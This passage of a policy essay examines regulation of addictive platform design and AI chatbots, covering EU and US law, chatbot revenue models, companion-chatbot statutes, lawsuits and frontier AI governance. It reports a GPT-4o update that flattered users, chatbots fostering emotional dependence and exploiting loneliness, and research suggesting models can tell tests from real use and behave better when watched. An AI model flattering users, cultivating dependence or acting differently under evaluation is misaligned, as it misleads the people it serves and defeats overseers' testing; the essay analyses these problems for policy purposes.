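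In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law with its addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time warnings. It suggested switching off infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and changing the recommendation system. TikTok rejected the findings. The Commission also reached preliminary findings against Meta in 2026. Such findings do not decide a case. The company can reply or offer binding commitments, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of worldwide turnover if it confirms the breach.

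An earlier case shows the Commission can act quickly when a feature is new. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings within weeks, and TikTok suspended the scheme two days later. That August TikTok made a binding promise not to bring the scheme back or launch another that would get around the withdrawal. It gave up little, since the scheme had barely started. It has fought much harder to keep its endless feed, which is the core of its business.

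### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would apply to small companies as well as large platforms. It would ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*. It would also prohibit any business from designing an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Regulators could use this general prohibition against tricks that are not among the ten.

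The Commission could add patterns to the list without a new law. The European Parliament and the Council could block an addition but would not have to vote for it. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices in physical shops. Another provision bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital rules.

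The proposal is milder on addictive features, requiring companies to let users switch off those that they designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably foresee would do so. It lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI. The rules would be stricter for games, where under-18s could not buy loot boxes and adults could disable them.

According to Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, a separate reform of enforcement would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The maximum fine from national authorities would be lower, but at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. If Parliament and the Council agree to the Act, companies would have only 12 months after it entered into force to redesign their services. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent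 €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time.

### Would the Act catch the next feature?

The fixed list of ten tricks is the easiest part of the Act to get around, because a company can look for one that isn't on the list. The power to extend the list helps, but an extension would take months, and a large platform can test a new design on millions of users in a week. Belgium's loot box ban also suggests that a rule achieves little if nobody checks whether companies obey it.

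The general prohibition covers more designs but is slower to enforce, because regulators would have to show that a particular design was likely to manipulate people. Domínguez de Olazábal blames the spread of dark patterns partly on that kind of case-by-case proof. The threat of a 6% fine should still make lawyers more cautious about unlisted tricks than the old rules did.

The off-switch requirement covers addictive features much better because it applies to what a feature does, whatever its name. A replacement for autoplay that encouraged compulsive use would need a switch from its first day. The American rule that credit card penalties must be "reasonable and proportional" worked similarly, and banks found no new fee to replace the lost ones. But the credit card rule reduced the fee for everybody, while the off switch helps only people who find it and use it.

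Few people change default settings. When Apple required users' consent for tracking, only about a quarter gave it, although far more had left tracking on when they had to search for a way to refuse it. An off switch for addictive features likewise puts the effort on the user who wants to stop. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that, among people who told the Commission they supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred such features to be off until the user turns them on.

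A company that earns more when people leave a feature on has little reason to make it easy to turn off. Large platforms in the EU already have to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed after they had chosen another one. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to respect users' choice. The new Act's ban on undermining its rules should make such cases easier to win, though someone would still have to notice the problem.

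In the earlier example of an app company with ten equally profitable addictive features, banning one reduces the total by 1%. If a quarter of users switched all ten off, the total would fall by a quarter, the same as with a 25% levy on revenue. If only one user in a hundred did, the switch would achieve no more than the ban. The Act's effect on addictive design therefore depends on the share of users who switch the features off, which nobody yet knows. Trials in which researchers removed autoplay or ranked feeds cannot be used to estimate that share, because participants did not have to find a setting.

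The Act does little to change what companies earn from attention. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog says the Commission's preferred option had included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising omits it. The article does ban ads based on profiling when the advertiser is reasonably certain that the user is a minor, and ads based on sensitive data such as health. Before the proposal, the DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) called for a ban on unfair design that dealt with "the root cause rather than isolated symptoms". The Commission has proposed a broad rule against symptoms, though it includes better means of updating the rule than most tobacco and gambling rules had.

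### Free speech and Section 230 in the United States

An American legislature that copied the European proposal would face two obstacles. The first is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and courts often treat software as speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, ruling that games deserve the same protection as books. The second obstacle is Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post.

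The outcome depends largely on how closely a court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, a government must show that its rule is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling purpose, and few rules survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, the purpose need only be important, and the rule may restrict somewhat more speech than necessary. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to rules that depend on the content of the speech.

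California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, passed in 2024, has tested several kinds of rule at once. It forbids platforms to show minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent, limits notifications at night and during school hours, and sets protective defaults. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued to stop it. In September 2025 a federal appeals court gave a split ruling:

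- **Addictive feeds:** the court let this part stand for the time being. It did not decide whether the rule was constitutional, because NetChoice could not bring that claim on its members' behalf.
- **Private accounts by default:** the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the rule.
- **Hidden like counts by default:** the court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the rule.

The first ruling left companies free to sue in their own names, and Meta, Google and TikTok did so in November 2025. New York passed a similar law on feeds in 2024.

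Courts have not settled whether a feed counts as speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and ranks posts according to its own standards, but it left open whether this holds for an algorithm that responds only to what users do online. Engagement feeds fit that description quite well, and a court that saw them as products for holding attention, not as speech, could allow much stricter rules.

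Disclosure rules are vulnerable in court too. Colorado passed a law requiring platforms to warn minors about the effects of social media after an hour's use in a day, or late at night. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked it because the state lacked a good enough reason to make companies deliver its message. Rules about who may use a site have done better, at least for pornography. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required pornographic sites to check visitors' ages.

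The First Amendment also limits rules that target incentives. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mostly on a few large newspapers. A tax aimed at a few social media companies could face the same objection, and courts have already ruled against part of Maryland's advertising tax.

Lawsuits over product design can sometimes avoid Section 230, but it is unclear which design claims qualify. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously, because the claim concerned Snap's own product rather than a post. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later presided over the Oakland trial, ruled that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds and the lack of default limits on use, but she allowed claims over weak age checks and parental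 controls. In Los Angeles, a state court let the jury consider endless feeds and autoplay. Meta and Google argued during that trial that the evidence included matters Section 230 protects, and an appeals court may have to decide what the law covers.

Settlements can go further than statutes because a company can agree to something that a legislature could not impose. Less than a year after the appeals court blocked California's rule on like counts, Meta promised the states that it would stop showing like counts to minors. But the promise binds only Meta, so a rival can keep showing them to the same teenagers and draw some of their time away from Meta. A rule that covers every company is meant to prevent this.

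## AI chatbots and the companies that build them

Facebook and YouTube had sold advertising for well over a decade before a jury examined their design. Laws on chatbots have come sooner. New York's rules on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, three months before OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, so lawmakers can still influence how chatbot companies earn money.

### How chatbots earn money

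Most chatbot companies sell subscriptions, usually at about $20 a month. Each message costs the company money to answer, so a subscriber who chats all day is less profitable than one who rarely logs in. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200 plan because people used it so much. Subscriptions reward companies for customers' attachment, because attached customers keep paying, but not for long sessions.

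Suppose a chatbot subscription is $20 a month and an hour of chat costs the company 10 cents. A casual customer who chats for 10 hours a month and cancels after five months brings in $95 after that cost. A customer who has come to depend on the chatbot, chats for 60 hours a month and stays for 20 months brings in $280. A tax on digital advertising would not change that difference, because the money comes from subscriptions.

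With advertising, a chatbot company earns more the longer people use its product, provided the ads shown in an hour bring in more than the messages cost. *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief (Bernstein, 2026), says that companies that run companion chatbots are increasingly turning to advertising. OpenAI shows ads on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan. The company said that the ads would not influence answers and that it did not optimise ChatGPT for time spent.

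Some companies also earn money from purchases. Replika, a companion app, sells clothes for the user's virtual friend, and users who love the character value the clothes more. In 2025 OpenAI began to let Americans buy from some shops inside ChatGPT, and the shops paid a fee on each sale. OpenAI said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed, but the fee is a commission, and commissions can bias advice, as they did with the Indian insurance agents.

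Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. A company that measures user satisfaction would record the flattery as an improvement.

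### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing a flattering version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and users were soon posting examples of it praising absurd business plans. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how an update made its chatbot flatter users more. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery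 in check.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users had responded well. The company had discussed the risk of flattery but had no test for it in its release process. OpenAI's specification for its models has an entire section against flattery, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out (quoted in Fortune, 2025), but its training signals overrode that rule.

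Supporters of leaving the profit motive alone can point out that OpenAI fixed GPT‑4o's sycophancy within days, without a regulator. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to change its training methods and system prompts. It later promised to block future releases over bad behaviour even when user ratings were good. But it acted after public ridicule, and a slightly less flattering model might have attracted none. In the dark pattern experiments, too, only the aggressive version made people angry.

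Some customers preferred the warmer GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained so much that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That was hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom described the loss as a bereavement.

### State laws on companion chatbots

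New York requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. Companies must also have a procedure for detecting users who talk about suicide and directing them to help. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation.

California's law, in force since January 2026, has a similar suicide rule and adds protections for users the company knows are minors. The company must remind these users every three hours to take a break and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images for them. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so the law combines a product rule with liability. An earlier draft also restricted unpredictable rewards like those of slot machines, but legislators removed that part.

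It is too early to say what either law has achieved. California will not receive the first annual reports on how often companies refer users to crisis services until July 2027, and those reports will not show whether anyone became less dependent. The three-hour reminders are a weak tool because a teenager who chats for two hours every evening would never see a repeat reminder. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that reminding isolated people that their companion is not human could make them feel worse.

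Neither law required the biggest change of that period. In November 2025 Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with them. The company was facing lawsuits from families, and senators had just introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. As with social media in Australia, the effect depends on how well the company identifies children who give a false age.

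### Europe's proposals

The European Commission has proposed two laws that would go further. The EU KIDS Act, published in September 2026, covers chatbots that minors can use. Companies would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a child had said in earlier conversations, except for safety. Social networks and games could not switch a chatbot on automatically for minors or display it prominently. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said chatbots would no longer be able to play the role of "human friends" to minors.

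The proposed Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let adults turn off AI features that simulate a relationship to prolong the conversation, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, which summarised press reports on a leaked draft. This could help someone who uses ChatGPT for work and finds that it has become a confidant. It would do little for Replika users, because the relationship is the product and anyone who wanted to turn it off could delete the app.

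The people most likely to become dependent may also get little extra protection. EU consumer law lets authorities judge a practice by its effect on vulnerable people when the practice targets them. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that vulnerability online comes and goes with loneliness, exhaustion or money trouble. The proposal would recognise a misfortune or circumstance only if it was grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment, the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports. Ordinary loneliness might not qualify, even though the experiments with simulated users showed that a chatbot can learn to recognise and exploit it.

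### Approval before sale, and recalls

Bernstein wants governments to treat companion chatbots like medicines. Companies would have to show that a new chatbot was safe before selling it, and a regulator could recall chatbots already on the market. She describes proposed bans on companions for children as effectively recalls, because a company could bring the product back once it met a safety standard. The power to recall also changes incentives even if the regulator rarely uses it, since companies test more carefully when they could lose the product. Like other supporters of product rules, Bernstein expects a minimum standard for all companies to free them from having to match their rivals' addictive designs.

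Approval suits medicines because a drug stays the same after its trial. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. If each had needed a six-month trial, the company could not have released them at that pace. A regulator could exempt small changes, but OpenAI had expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle.

OpenAI's April update would also have passed any approval process that relied on the tests the company was using. OpenAI then withdrew the update, which was roughly a recall without a regulator. Recalls can upset users, as the reaction to the loss of GPT-4o showed. In 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play shortly after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the change in their companions distressed many users. The company restored the feature for existing customers within weeks.

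### Why trained behaviour is hard to define

An engineer can find the code for autoplay and switch it off, but a chatbot's flattery is a tendency spread through the whole model that appears in only some conversations. An inspector who reads a single answer often cannot tell whether it is flattery, because "You were right to leave" may be good advice to one person and flattery to another.

Dependence is harder still because it builds up over time. Roeingh imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. None of these messages looks harmful alone, but over months they may lead the child to rely on it instead of other people. The same design may affect a 10-year-old differently from a 17-year-old.

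Banning a single chatbot feature, such as memory, can do both good and harm. Memory makes a companion chatbot feel like someone who knows the user, so restricting it should weaken attachment. But a chatbot that forgot a child's suicidal remarks overnight would miss the warning the next day, which is why the KIDS Act has a safety exception. A company would then have to decide which memories the exception covers.

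Roeingh also notes that the KIDS Act does not expressly cover training, even though training can produce agreeable, human-like behaviour that nobody chose. A rule could instead restrict the training signal, for example by banning rewards based on how long users stay. Time spent is easier to define than dependence, but the rule would need inspectors inside the company and would not cover indirect signals such as thumbs-up ratings.

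Regulators could also measure chatbots' tendency to side with the user. In a 2025 study, Cheng and colleagues described the same moral conflict to models from each side's point of view, and the models told both sides they were in the right in 48% of cases. A legislature could cap that rate and let companies decide how to stay under it, which would be close to an outcome standard.

Like Volkswagen's cars, a chatbot might behave better in tests than in normal use, possibly without any engineer intending it. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could often tell a test conversation from a real one, so a model might learn to be frank in conversations that look like tests and flattering in the rest. Testing on samples of real conversations would make this harder, but users would have to accept that someone might read theirs.

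### Lawsuits, advertising limits and tax credits

Lawsuits over users' deaths are the main way the law already affects chatbot companies' incentives. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its characters. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026.

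In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. They said the company had rushed the release of GPT-4o and built the model to encourage dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly told him to seek help.

Character.AI and OpenAI both changed their products before any court ordered them to. Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, and OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. The companies may have been responding as much to publicity as to possible damages, but the lawsuits produced the publicity. Section 230 should also protect these companies less than it protects social media platforms, because chatbots generate their own text.

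Liability works less well for ordinary dependence on chatbots than for deaths. A death can lead to a lawsuit, with the chat log as evidence, but a person who gradually stops seeing friends is unlikely to sue. Lawsuits therefore give companies much more reason to improve how they handle suicidal users than to make their chatbots less absorbing.

Limiting advertising would reduce what a company earns from an extra hour of chat, but it would not affect a business that relies on users' attachment to sell subscriptions. A ban on using conversations to target ads would be narrower and probably more useful, since what people confide in chatbots is valuable to advertisers. Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads in December 2025, though not in the EU or Britain. No one has yet measured how such a ban would affect a chatbot's behaviour.

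A government could also reward safety research with a tax credit. Such credits do increase research spending. Nicholas Bloom, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen (2002) estimated that a 10% fall in the cost of research raises spending on it by about 1% at first and 10% in the long run. But companies also relabel other costs as research to qualify. Zhao Chen and colleagues (2021) estimated that relabelling made up about a quarter of the extra research reported under a Chinese scheme.

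Commercial work is especially easy to relabel as safety research, because much of the work that makes a model obey instructions also makes it sell better. Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) found that scores on many safety tests rose with a model's general ability. A tax credit for safety research could therefore pay companies for work they would have done anyway. A credit that only reduces a tax bill also gives no immediate benefit to a company that makes no profit.

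### Does a public benefit corporation bind a company?

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, are public benefit corporations registered in Delaware. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed, can sue directors for neglecting that balance, so a harmed user cannot sue on this ground.

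A company can also easily give up its benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024, which became widely known only when CNBC reported it in August 2025. By then xAI had launched its companions mode, though nobody can say whether it would have done so if it had remained a benefit corporation.

Control by a non-profit board, a stronger constraint than public benefit corporation status, did not stop OpenAI from releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. The board had tried to use its power in November 2023 by dismissing Altman, but almost all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

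When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained conditions that constrain the company more than its new legal form does. The non-profit appoints the company's directors, who may consider only the company's mission when deciding safety questions. A safety committee at the non-profit can also stop a release. These terms resemble the governance orders that courts can impose and, like those orders, depend on someone being willing to use them.

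Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its directors. In February 2026, the company still gave up a 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that stopping while others continued would let less careful developers take the lead. A public purpose may change what a company's managers want, but the company still faces competition.

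### Rules on uses, models and companies

The most advanced models raise further worries, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and systems that deceive their makers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, compares three ways to decide whom a law should cover.

| The law applies to | Example | What it can miss |
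|---|---|---|
| Certain uses of AI | Texas House Bill 1709 (2025 session) | Dangers inside the developer, before anyone uses the system |
| Models above a technical threshold | California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Powerful models trained with less computing power |
| Companies that spend heavily on AI | Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | Small companies, including many companion apps |

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on how AI is used can burden developers as much as rules on the developers themselves. A hospital or bank that faces a lot of paperwork for each use of AI may buy less of it.

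Rules on AI models must define which models they cover. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a threshold meant to capture the generation after GPT-4. Soon after the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which performs better when given more time on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many of the leading models at mathematics and coding and would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

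Regulators would also have to decide what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing power used in failed training runs or to generate synthetic training data. The answers matter because a company could arrange its work to stay just under the threshold.

Later events have supported them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, kept the 10²⁶-operation threshold for frontier developers and reserved its stricter duties for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models would not meet the law's definition of a frontier model unless the company had built them from larger ones.

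Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research or computing power. The law could then cover everything the company does, including how it protects secret algorithms and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. They point out that financial and insurance regulation already works this way, because risky products in those industries change quickly.

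This approach determines which companies to regulate, but not how. The same law could set a product rule, require an audit or restrict staff bonuses. It answers part of the Hydra argument, because a company cannot escape by renaming a product or changing how it trains a model. But its coverage shrinks as training gets cheaper, because a company below the spending threshold may soon be able to build what only the largest could build a year earlier. It is also unsuitable for companion chatbots, since a small app maker can adapt someone else's open model for very little money.

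### Competition as the incentive to fix

In 2026 several developers argued that competition, rather than the wish for profit, pushes them to take risks. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) had modelled such competition as a race in which a team can go faster by skimping on safety. In their model the danger usually grows with the number of teams, and it can also grow when teams know how far ahead their rivals are.

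A simpler example shows why companies might ask for a rule. Suppose two companies can each release a risky system now or wait. If both wait, each earns 10. If only one waits, it earns 4 and its rival earns 14. If neither waits, each earns 7. Releasing now pays better whatever the other does, so both release and earn 7, although each would earn more if both waited. A fine of 5 for releasing early makes waiting the better choice. If the rival waits, releasing now earns 9 and waiting earns 10. If the rival releases, releasing now earns 2 and waiting earns 4.

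Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that frontier companies be required to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed his earlier call for a slowdown in September.

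These are mostly rules on conduct, but they would work by changing incentives. A company gains much less by rushing a model out if it has to wait before using that model to get further ahead. But the rules would not bind a developer in another country. In the example, a company earns 4 instead of 7 if it waits while a foreign rival doesn't, and it would probably lobby to end the rule.

Companies that agreed among themselves to fix the problem could break competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back a product. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. American courts generally let competitors lobby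 together for a law, so a joint request for regulation is legally safer than a private agreement.

Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the competition experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption would also be risky because companies allowed to discuss release dates for safety reasons might find it easy to discuss prices too.

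David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The worry is that large companies want rules that only they can afford. If testing and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%. The American tobacco settlement is a precedent, because it led states to pass laws that made it harder for new rivals to undercut the largest companies.

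The criticism applies to some rules more than others. A waiting period that started only when a company built a much stronger model would mostly slow the leaders and give others time to catch up. Fixed costs for every developer would instead favor the leaders, though exempting developers below a revenue or spending threshold would avoid most of that. The companies' support for the rules is a good reason to have someone else write them, though it does not show that the rules are bad.

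### When the harm is too large to pay for

Shavell's point that small firms can lose only what they have also applies to the largest firms when the harm is a catastrophe. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers (2020) estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a loss that large, perhaps because its model helps someone make a biological weapon. The expected harm is $16 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $500 million. Spending $1 billion to remove the risk would cost the company more than its expected loss.

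Compulsory insurance could help by pricing the risk in advance, but insurers would also need to be able to pay. In late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. In 1957 it capped the industry's liability and set up a scheme to pay for accidents, while relying on licensing and inspection to prevent them.

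The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) suggests a way to apply liability before an AI catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that a court can compensate, and the incident shows that the developer was also risking a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that larger risk. This only works if such an incident happens before the catastrophe and somebody recognises the larger risk, and the limits American courts place on punitive damages could make the payment too small.

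Rules written after the event are poorly suited to a disaster that happens once, because the regulator has no chance to learn and adjust. Britain capped payday loans and betting stakes after years of complaints, and it could adjust both rules as it saw their effects. Those harms were spread over many people and many years, so a slow response still prevented most of the later harm. Weitzman's analysis also favours a firm limit over a price when missing the target slightly could be ruinous.

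Nobody knows exactly what the limit should forbid, so Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main job of a law today is to collect evidence before dangerous abilities appear. SB 53 does some of this by requiring large developers to publish their safety plans, and frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Its largest penalty is $1 million per violation, less than OpenAI earned per hour in 2025.

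Approval before sale may also come too late for these systems. Someone could steal a model before its release, or a company could use one internally to write code and design its successor long before any customer sees it. Rules on uses would not apply at that stage, and no one outside the company would have an injury to sue over. Inspectors would have to be inside the company during development.
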